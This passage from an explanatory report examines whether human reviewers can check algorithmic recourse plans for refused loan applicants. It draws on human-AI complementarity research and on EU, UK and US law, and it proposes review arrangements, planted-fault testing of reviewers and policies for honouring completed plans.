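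The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same experimental design produced both results, with an AI that was 73% accurate each time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
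| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse this mathematically. For yes-or-no decisions, people improve on the machine only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. If e is the share of its answers that are wrong, this means:

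e × hit rate > (1 − e) × false-alarm rate

When the machine is wrong one time in ten, human review improves accuracy only if reviewers reject its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject its right ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of its mistakes must therefore reject less than about 9% of its right answers. Per 100 answers, people spoiled four more than they corrected in the hotel task, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled in the bird task.

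This formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption for recourse. An applicant might lose a few days if a reviewer stops a sound plan to ask them a question, but could lose two years if the reviewer releases a faulty one. A lender could therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than the formula allows, if its reviewers followed them up quickly.

Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the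 researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may contain errors. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, and almost none of the studies are the same.

Both analyses compare combinations with an AI that can do the whole task alone. Recourse software can't, because it lacks some information about the applicant's life. Campagner and colleagues discuss "broken leg" cases, in which a person correctly spots the machine's error. The name comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that they have just broken a leg. A reviewer who knows that an applicant looks after a parent is in the observer's position. But having the information isn't always enough, as most of the online counsellors followed the counterfactual even with the timetable in front of them.

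People may also stop looking for errors when they think the machine is better than they are. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and found that people could become less likely to correct the AI when it was much better than they were, which they call a "dominance trap". People and AI together could still do well when people sometimes accepted wrong advice, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes. This matters when a lender chooses reviewers, because someone trained to apply the same criteria as the model will probably miss the same problems.

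Feedback may help people learn when to trust a machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions that gave participants feedback by showing them the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although that estimate was also consistent with no gain. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

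Recourse reviewers would rarely get feedback this good. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. An applicant might take a year to complete a plan, or never reapply, and a reviewer who stops a plan normally won't find out whether it would have worked. Reviewers could learn much sooner from planted faults, or from applicants who say straight away that a plan is impossible.

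Another option is to ask people to judge a case before they see the machine's advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* cites earlier research in which people were less likely to follow wrong advice once they had made a decision. But in the paper's own experiment, this benefit seemed to disappear when the AI then explained why its choice was better than the person's. The therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment also made their own assessments first, and their performance still fell after they saw wrong outputs.

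An AI can help reviewers by flagging its doubtful answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs with the same 66% accuracy that differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When it did so better, people using the AI were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. In recourse, a confidence score could draw reviewers' attention to plans that only just pass the model.

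Dividing the work between a person and a machine may be more promising than having the person repeat the machine's task. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding does fit the heart-trace work, where practitioners judged whether a change made medical sense and the computer tested whether it altered the diagnosis.

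### Could a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argued that people can't do the checking the policies require. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which legitimises flawed algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

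The same could happen with recourse. Suppose a lender's model is unfair to part-time workers, and a reviewer approves every plan for one of them to work longer hours. Each plan may be valid and feasible. The approvals would make it look as if someone had checked the system, when the reviewer had only checked whether people could adapt to it. If an applicant complained, the lender could blame the reviewer, who had no power to change the model.

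The Joint Research Centre's results support the first part of Green's argument. Its interviews give some support to the second, since reviewers who see themselves as representing their employer are unlikely to challenge the employer's system. The EU Policy Lab's own account of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

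One reply is that some decisions still need a person. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) studied how people and automated systems work together on lending decisions and concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This is a good argument for giving people time to look into unusual applications, but a much weaker one for having someone glance at every decision, which is the kind of oversight most open to Green's objection.

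Berger and colleagues' findings also suggest that experiments may make people look worse at overseeing AI than they could be. Most experiments gave participants a single session, with no practice or feedback. Professionals who had years to learn a system's weaknesses might do better. But an institution can't assume this, especially if its reviewers never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

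Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human checks it planned would work. It could adopt the algorithm only if these justifications were then approved in a democratic public review. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI legislation, similarly argues for using human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

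A private lender has no equivalent of a democratic vote, but it could still meet the demand for evidence. It would need to measure reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for each kind of fault, because a reviewer who spots impossible changes well may be unable to tell whether a plan will lead to approval under next year's model.

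## What does the law require of institutions?

A refused applicant might want any of four things from the lender: an explanation of the refusal, a person to look at the case, a chance to argue that the decision was wrong, or, if they accept it, advice on how to get approved next time. The law could impose a separate duty for each, and an institution can meet one without the others. For example, the invented lender could truthfully tell its applicant that debt counted against them, yet have nobody available to hear that the debt figure is out of date.

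The table compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Their most important conditions and exceptions follow.

| Law | Who has the duty | Explain the decision | Make a human able to intervene | Let the person contest it | Say how to succeed next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that controls the data processing | Yes | Yes, if the person asks | Yes | No |
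| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer | No | Yes, by designing the system for oversight | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The institution that uses the system | Yes | No | Not directly | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | The organisation that controls the data processing | Yes | Yes, if the person asks | Yes | No |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | Yes, by giving the main reasons | No | No general right, but applicants can sue over discrimination | No |

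None of these laws requires an institution to give a refused person a plan that works.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

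These rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might hope to avoid them by having an employee sign off every score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in 2023 when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The company that calculates the score can therefore have duties under Article 22 even if someone at a bank makes the final decision.

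The CJEU said more about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

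The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could probably meet this standard by telling its applicant that $10,000 less debt would have led to approval.

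The ruling permits such explanations but does not require them, and it does not say that the person must be able to make the change. An expert appointed by the Austrian court gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind CK's score. Telling her that she would have passed with a different date of birth would give her nothing to act on. The CJEU also held that the main purpose of this right to information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which puts contesting a decision ahead of planning for the next one.

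Companies can't avoid giving an explanation just by calling their model a trade secret. They must show the information they want to protect to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an institution must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, the institution must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also lets ministers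 specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A loan officer who confirms hundreds of refusals an hour would have a weak claim to meaningful involvement, much weaker than that of an officer who can phone applicants and overturn refusals.

Under both regimes, adding a person to the process can reduce an applicant's rights. If the loan officer is meaningfully involved, the safeguards for solely automated decisions, including the right to contest, no longer apply. The applicant loses a right they could use themselves and instead gets a check by someone who works for the lender. This leaves the applicant worse off if the loan officer is no better at spotting faults than many of the professionals in the experiments.

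EU law may also change. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a separate proposal that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval in July 2026.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act regulates the systems themselves as well as the decisions. Its central requirement is that developers design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires the institutions that use these systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*EU AI Act human oversight*). Neither article gives an applicant the right to speak to those people.

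Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person the right to ask the institution for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. These uses include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

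Article 86 partly fills the gap left by the word "solely". *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out that the article covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system's output, as well as fully automated ones. So an applicant could ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision. But the article doesn't mention a right to contest the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

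Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

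If a high-risk system was already on the market before the new dates, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could keep using an unchanged scoring system for years without taking on these duties. Lenders often retrain their models, so their duties may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR still applies to systems that the Act doesn't yet cover.

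### True reasons that don't help

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the "principal reasons" in an adverse-action notice. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), these reasons should let applicants detect discrimination, correct mistakes in the data, and find out how to get approved in future. Lenders typically list up to four features, the number the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recommends. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this reason-code format on career counsellors.

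US fair-lending laws place duties on lenders. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that these laws don't cover companies that only sell credit scores, whereas the SCHUFA ruling can place duties directly on such companies.

Black and colleagues also report that the CFPB has removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A practice has a disparate impact when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. Lenders must still send notices giving their reasons, because the Act itself requires this separately. Courts have also consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact, whatever the regulation says. But enforcement could weaken. Black and colleagues conclude from 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and others in the industry that regular inspections by regulators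 have been the main reason lenders work on compliance. They describe the current administration as actively dismantling this system.

A lender can comply fully and still send a notice that is true but useless for planning. Suppose the invented applicant could earn at most $10,000 more. "Income too low" would be a true reason for the refusal, because every extra dollar of income raises the score. But an extra $10,000 would bring the score only to 5, and they need 6. Cheon and colleagues call this a reason without recourse.

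They measure the problem with a responsiveness score:

responsiveness of a feature = permitted changes to it that lead to approval ÷ all permitted changes to it

If the invented lender records amounts in steps of $5,000, the applicant could raise their income to either of two higher levels. Neither leads to approval, so income has a responsiveness of 0%. They could reduce their debt to any of four lower levels, and three of those lead to approval, so debt has a responsiveness of 75%. The calculation includes the side effects of a change, such as getting older while building up a longer account history. It treats all changes as equally likely because people who receive a notice that lists only features don't know how much to change them.

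Cheon and colleagues trained credit models on three public datasets and generated a notice for everyone the models refused. They chose the features for each notice with SHAP and LIME, two widely used programs that estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a standard type of scoring model.

| Refused applicants | FICO home-equity loans | German credit | GiveMeSomeCredit |
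|---|---|---|---|
| Could get approved by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Would have to change several at once | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could not get approved by any permitted change | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Got a SHAP notice on which no feature would work alone | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Got a LIME notice on which no feature would work alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

On the FICO data, 41.0% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but only 22.7% got a SHAP notice that listed such a feature. Almost half of the people who needed only one change were therefore not told what it was. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, lowered the share of SHAP notices that listed no such feature only from 77.3% to 70.3%. Some people who got these notices could still have succeeded by changing several of the listed features together, but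 they weren't told this.

A notice can also mislead someone when it names a feature they could change to get approved. In another test with a more complex model, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the model would have approved them only if their income fell by at least $581. Anyone who saw "monthly income" on a notice would naturally try to earn more.

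These results come from the researchers' own models, not from notices that lenders sent, so the percentages may differ in practice. They still add to the doubt that reason codes would help borrowers as much as they helped the counsellors in Upadhyay and colleagues' study, where an extra star in any skill always raised the score.

Cheon and colleagues suggest listing only features that would lead to approval if changed alone. For people who can't get approved by any change, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. This would spare those applicants pointless effort, but it would also make it harder for them to object, and they have an especially good reason to ask whether the model is fair. Lenders could instead give the reasons for the refusal and say plainly that no change would lead to approval.

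Cheon and colleagues' scores also use only limits that apply to everyone, so debt would score 75% even for an applicant who can't pay it off any faster.

### Should the person change, or the decision?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse and contestation need different information. Recourse concerns a future decision, on the assumption that the model's refusal was correct and the institution is trying to help. Someone contesting a past decision suspects a mistake, and the institution may prefer that they don't find it. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving someone information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

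In their example, a model rejects Kenji's job application. He would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can plan around the first fact, but the second gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer that gave him only the first would be telling the truth but hiding discrimination. Recourse software would usually do this because it leaves out features that people can't change, which are often the features an employer has no right to use.

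There is a good case for recourse when a decision is correct. If the invented applicant really couldn't afford the loan, a complaint would probably fail, and if it succeeded, it might leave them with a debt they couldn't repay. A plan gives them something to work towards. Huang and Grote also discuss a defence of recourse based on the capability approach, an ethical theory that judges how well off people are by the real options they have. On this view, a plan is valuable because it gives someone another option, but only if they can carry it out and it suits their needs.

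The argument for contestation is that recourse puts all the work on the applicant, even when the institution made the mistake. Suppose the invented applicant owes only $10,000, but the lender's file lists $20,000. With the correct figure, they would have scored 6 and got the loan. They would see the error at once if the lender told them that a debt of $10,000 would have been low enough, but if it recommended earning $15,000 more, they could spend a year on a plan they didn't need.

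Huang and Grote point out that whether a counterfactual reveals a clerical error depends largely on luck. Showing applicants their recorded data is simpler and more reliable. It also takes little effort compared with a year of unnecessary work, so it should come before any plan.

Other errors are harder to find. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. To argue that he was discriminated against, he would also have to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had supporting reports from earlier jobs, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have any.

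Testing each protected characteristic separately is also not enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check: three for two characteristics and 31 for five. An institution that chooses which of these results to disclose could leave out the damaging ones.

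Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves. Behm could ask what would have happened with a different test result, then with a different race. GAM Coach already lets applicants try different values, but to help them contest a decision, it would also have to include features they can't change. The institution would need to limit how many queries people make, because enough answers could reveal the model or other people's private data.

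People may not know which questions to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To object, he would have to know both what his condition does and why the model links veganism with fatigue. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people choose their questions and interpret the answers. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and might expose business secrets or help people game the model, and they leave open how much cost would be reasonable.

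## How should human checks be arranged?

An institution can't afford to give every refused applicant a case worker of the kind Huang and Grote describe, so it has to decide which checks need a person. The six steps below are a proposal based on the research, not established practice.

1. Ask whether the original decision was correct.
2. Compute plans and test each one automatically.
3. Ask the affected person about their limits, then compute and test again.
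4. Offer a few different plans, together with the main reasons for the refusal.
5. Refer doubtful cases to an expert.
6. Record what happens when the person reapplies.

No institution appears to have published an account of running such a process. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) also found no public dataset of real recourse. The closest real example it found was the reason codes on American refusal notices, such as "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which doesn't specify how many cards is too many. Path to Apple Card gives real applicants steps to complete, but Olckers and Walsh describe a lender setting requirements, not people checking them.

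### From refusal to reapplication

Checks should start with the original decision because, as Huang and Grote argue, showing people their records is an easy way to find errors, and a correction can make the later steps unnecessary. Wachter and colleagues point out that someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items, so the lender should mark the ones that mattered most to the decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs a reviewer at this stage, before anyone suggests a plan.

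The computer then runs the tests that people can't do by eye. These should show whether a plan has a safety margin in case the applicant falls short, and whether it still works if the applicant overshoots, circumstances change along the way, or the lender switches to a planned new model. The lender can report the results on an explanation card like those of Günther and colleagues.

The applicant could supply much of the information the software lacks by answering three questions: whether any of the changes is impossible, how far they could go with the others, and when they need a decision. Suppose the applicant could earn at most $10,000 more and pay off at most $5,000 of debt. The software could then suggest earning $10,000 more and saving $10,000, or changing income, savings and debt by $5,000 each. Both options score exactly 6, so the lender would have to test them again and check whether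 the applicant's limits leave room for a safety margin.

Offering a few plans together with the main reasons may combine the benefits of the two formats that Upadhyay and colleagues tested. More students were accepted with two counterfactuals, while reason codes helped counsellors improvise around timetable problems. The experiments compared the formats but did not combine them, so a lender should run its own trial. The lender should also say which circumstances the software has ignored.

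A case is doubtful if the plan would take a long time, depends on an uncertain causal link, or conflicts with something the applicant has said. The algorithm's confidence is not a sufficient test, because it can grow, as HR-Bandit's does, without any new information about the applicant's life. Experts also need a specific question, such as whether a raise would increase this applicant's savings. If the lender asks only whether the plan looks reasonable, the experts may simply agree. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When an AI made wrong suggestions, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were.

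The last step produces evidence that the field lacks. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that recourse can let researchers observe the same person before and after an action. Its example is a student who retakes an exam after going to a teacher's office hours. Comparing the two results gives some evidence about the effect of the office hours, but other things may have changed between the exams. A lender would need to record the plan, what the applicant changed, the new decision and, if the loan was approved, whether the applicant repaid it. It would also need to contact a sample of people who never reapplied, since those with the worst plans may be among them.

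### What a reviewer may do

The errors a reviewer is likely to make depend partly on what the institution lets them do.

| Power | Error it invites | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Signing off everything | Test reviewers with faulty plans |
| Veto | Blocking anything unusual, because nobody finds out that a blocked plan would have worked | Follow every veto with a question to the applicant or a new plan |
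| Edit | Making a plan that suits the person but fails the model | Test the edited plan again |
| Choose among plans | Picking the least bad plan when none fits, or the one the reviewer would prefer | Allow "none of these", and let the affected person make the final choice |
| Reopen the decision | Favouring some applicants over others, or never using the power | Require written reasons and have a second person check a sample |

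A reviewer who can only approve has little reason to read carefully. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found a similar problem in recruitment. A manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on candidates the software had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

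Editing is the most useful power for someone who knows the applicant, but it is also the easiest to misuse. Suppose an adviser learns that the invented applicant can't pay off $10,000 of debt, and changes the plan to paying off $5,000 and saving another $10,000. This looks like a fair exchange because it involves more money in total, but the new score is 8 + 2 − 4.5 = 5.5, and the lender would refuse the loan. The adviser can't see this without knowing the decision boundary, but a computer can check it at once, so every edited plan should be tested this way before it reaches an applicant.

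Choosing from a list avoids this problem because every plan on it has already passed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites evidence that a person and a system together are more accurate on certain tasks when the person can choose only from the answers the system proposes. But the list has to contain a good answer. When neither of two counterfactuals fitted the timetable, most of the counsellors in Upadhyay and colleagues' study chose the extra semester.

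Reviewers can deal with a wrongful refusal only if they have the power to reopen the decision. Institutions can formally grant this power but discourage its use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear rules for doing so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

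A sensible division of roles would let advisers edit plans, applicants choose among them, and reviewers veto plans or reopen decisions. Reviewers also need a way to report a fault that affects many people. In *Human review*, the ICO suggests a fallback, such as a temporary return to manual processing, for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system.

### Checking 1,000 plans

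Suppose a lender's software produces 1,000 plans, and 100 of them don't suit the people who would receive them. A reviewer reads every plan and blocks 60% of the unsuitable ones and 15% of the suitable ones. The reviewer therefore blocks 60 unsuitable plans and 135 suitable ones, and misses 40 unsuitable plans.

The lender now releases 805 plans, of which about 5% are unsuitable, compared with 10% before the review. But the reviewer blocked more than two good plans for every bad one, and made 825 correct decisions, fewer than the 900 that would have been correct if every plan had been released. The review is still worthwhile if releasing a bad plan does more than 2.25 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That seems likely if a blocked plan leads to a phone call within days, and much less likely if the applicant hears nothing more.

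The lender could instead send the reviewer only plans that the automatic tests or the applicant's answers have flagged. Suppose 210 plans are flagged, including 70 of the 100 unsuitable ones. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 42 of these 70 and blocks 21 good plans. The 30 unsuitable plans that weren't flagged go to applicants without review.

| Arrangement | Plans read | Unsuitable plans caught | Unsuitable plans missed | Good plans blocked |
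|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 135 |
| Read flagged plans, with 70 unsuitable ones among them | 210 | 42 | 58 | 21 |
| The same, but extra time improves the reviewer's rates to 80% and 10% | 210 | 56 | 44 | 14 |
| Read flagged plans, with only 30 unsuitable ones among them | 210 | 18 | 82 | 27 |

All these rates are invented, but the assumption that extra time helps is plausible. In 35 hours, reviewers could spend about two minutes on each of 1,000 plans or ten minutes on each of 210, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little time among the things that can stop people noticing signs of a problem. However, flagged plans might be harder to judge, or a flag might make reviewers too suspicious.

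If error rates stay the same, reading every plan catches 18 more unsuitable plans than reading only the flagged ones, but it also blocks 114 more good ones. Reading every plan is better only if releasing a bad plan does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a good one. The last row shows the danger of weak flags. A lender that never asks applicants about their limits would probably flag few of the plans that clash with them, and its reviewer would spend most of the time on good plans.

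The lender can look for this problem by investigating a random sample of unflagged plans, including by calling the applicants. In a sample of 100, it should expect about four unsuitable plans if the flags work well and about nine if they work badly. It would need several such samples to tell the two cases apart with confidence.

Black and colleagues found that many American lenders already rate each model's risk and test the riskiest ones most thoroughly for discrimination. Reviewing individual recourse plans by risk would extend this practice.

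### Testing reviewers and giving them time

Planting faults in some plans would show whether reviewers catch closer to 60% or 20% of unsuitable plans. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

The test plans should use invented applicants and contain several kinds of fault. One might require longer hours when the applicant's notes rule them out, another might rely on money the applicant doesn't have, and a third might be valid only under last year's model. The lender should make sure no test plan reaches a real person. It should tell reviewers that some plans are tests, but not which ones.

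Small tests can't rank individual reviewers reliably. If someone catches 12 of 20 planted faults, their true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A lender would therefore have to combine results over many months or judge the review team as a whole.

Asking reviewers how confident they feel is no substitute for testing them with planted faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. The task was very different from reviewing a loan plan, but the results suggest that planted faults should include some that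 aren't obvious.

Test results are of little use if management rewards speed. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. The EDPS reports that staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The ICO recommends a manageable caseload, a log of every override and the reasons for it, and independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions.

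An American lender might best place these reviewers on its fair-lending team. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described having a unit responsible for compliance. Because the team's staff work for the lender, an outsider should sometimes repeat the checks. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could request counterfactuals directly from the institution's system. The institution would then need to keep a copy of the model it used for each decision.

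### What the process asks of applicants

Asking applicants about their limits can reveal private facts. An applicant may be unable to work longer hours because of an illness, a pregnancy or a relative who needs care. The software needs only the limit, so the form should record "no extra hours" and not the reason. The lender should keep the answers away from the staff and models that decide on the loan, because they could otherwise raise the requirement for an applicant who says a change is easy. Applicants who want to explain more can talk to an independent adviser, who passes on only the limits.

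This protection conflicts with record-keeping, because to learn whether plans work, the lender has to keep information for years longer than it otherwise would. It could store the plan, the broad type of limit and the result without the applicant's name, but a detailed plan may still identify someone. Applicants should be able to get a plan without agreeing to this longer storage.

The process also takes time from people who may have little of it. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) gives the example of raising a test score, which is easier for students who can pay for tutoring and several attempts. More questions would help reveal such differences but would take more of applicants' time. Three questions and a choice between two or three plans seem a reasonable limit for most applicants, with a phone line for those who want more help. Anyone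 who skips the questions should still get a plan, with a note that it hasn't been checked against their circumstances.

Budde and colleagues warn that recourse can backfire when people are blamed for failing to overturn a decision even though nobody gave them a plan they could carry out. To avoid this, the lender should record any case without a feasible plan as a limit of its own system.

### Should the lender honour a completed plan?

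An applicant may complete a plan and still be rejected because the lender has since retrained its model. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating the plan as a promise, which could mean freezing the model for each individual. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, consider it impractical to stop retraining. They propose adding every plan the lender has issued to the new training data, labelled as an approval, so that the new model approves most applicants who complete their plans.

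A weakness of this technique is that the labels are assumptions, since nobody has observed whether the people in the added records would repay. Most of the labels should be right if the plans make people better able to repay, but if the plans only make them look better on paper, the lender would be training its model to repeat a mistake.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, show why the type of plan matters. They describe a company that advises rejected programmers either to get a master's degree or to post code more often on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The degree teaches skills. The posts can come from a program that makes them automatically, and if many applicants use one, posting no longer indicates ability. The retrained model then ignores it, and the company rejects people who followed its own advice. König and colleagues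 call a recourse method performatively valid if, for every profile x among the people concerned,

h_new(x) ≥ h_old(x)

Here h is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the new model must approve everyone the old one would have approved, regardless of how much of its training data comes from people who followed plans.

König and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data. Ordinary counterfactuals and standard causal recourse both look for the easiest way to get the model's approval, and their plans often stopped working after the model was retrained. The third method looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the person truly qualified, and its plans stayed valid in a wide range of simulations. The researchers therefore advise recommending changes only to the causes of being qualified, not to its side effects. This would make promises easier to keep, but it wouldn't protect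 applicants from a recession or from competition for limited places. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), which simulated many applicants competing over time, found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions.

A promise to honour completed plans can become expensive in a severe recession. Suppose 300 applicants complete their plans, but under a routine model update the lender would refuse 30 of them because their chance of defaulting is 8%, not the usual 5%. Honouring all 30 plans would lead to about one more default than lending to 30 ordinary borrowers. In a severe recession, the lender might refuse 200 of the 300 under the new model because their chance of defaulting is 25%. Honouring those plans would lead to about 40 more defaults than lending to 200 ordinary borrowers.

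Ferrario and Loi argue that a bank would be wrong to keep every promise in the second situation, because the financial system could collapse if all banks did so. They also think it would be wrong to break promises without warning. They propose that the bank state the exceptions when it issues the plan. For example, a bank could say that it expects to honour 90% of plans in normal times and 70% under specified economic conditions, and that it offers no guarantee in a named emergency. The exceptions should depend on public figures, such as an economic index, or on data that an independent auditor can check. Applicants could then decide whether the plan is worth the effort.

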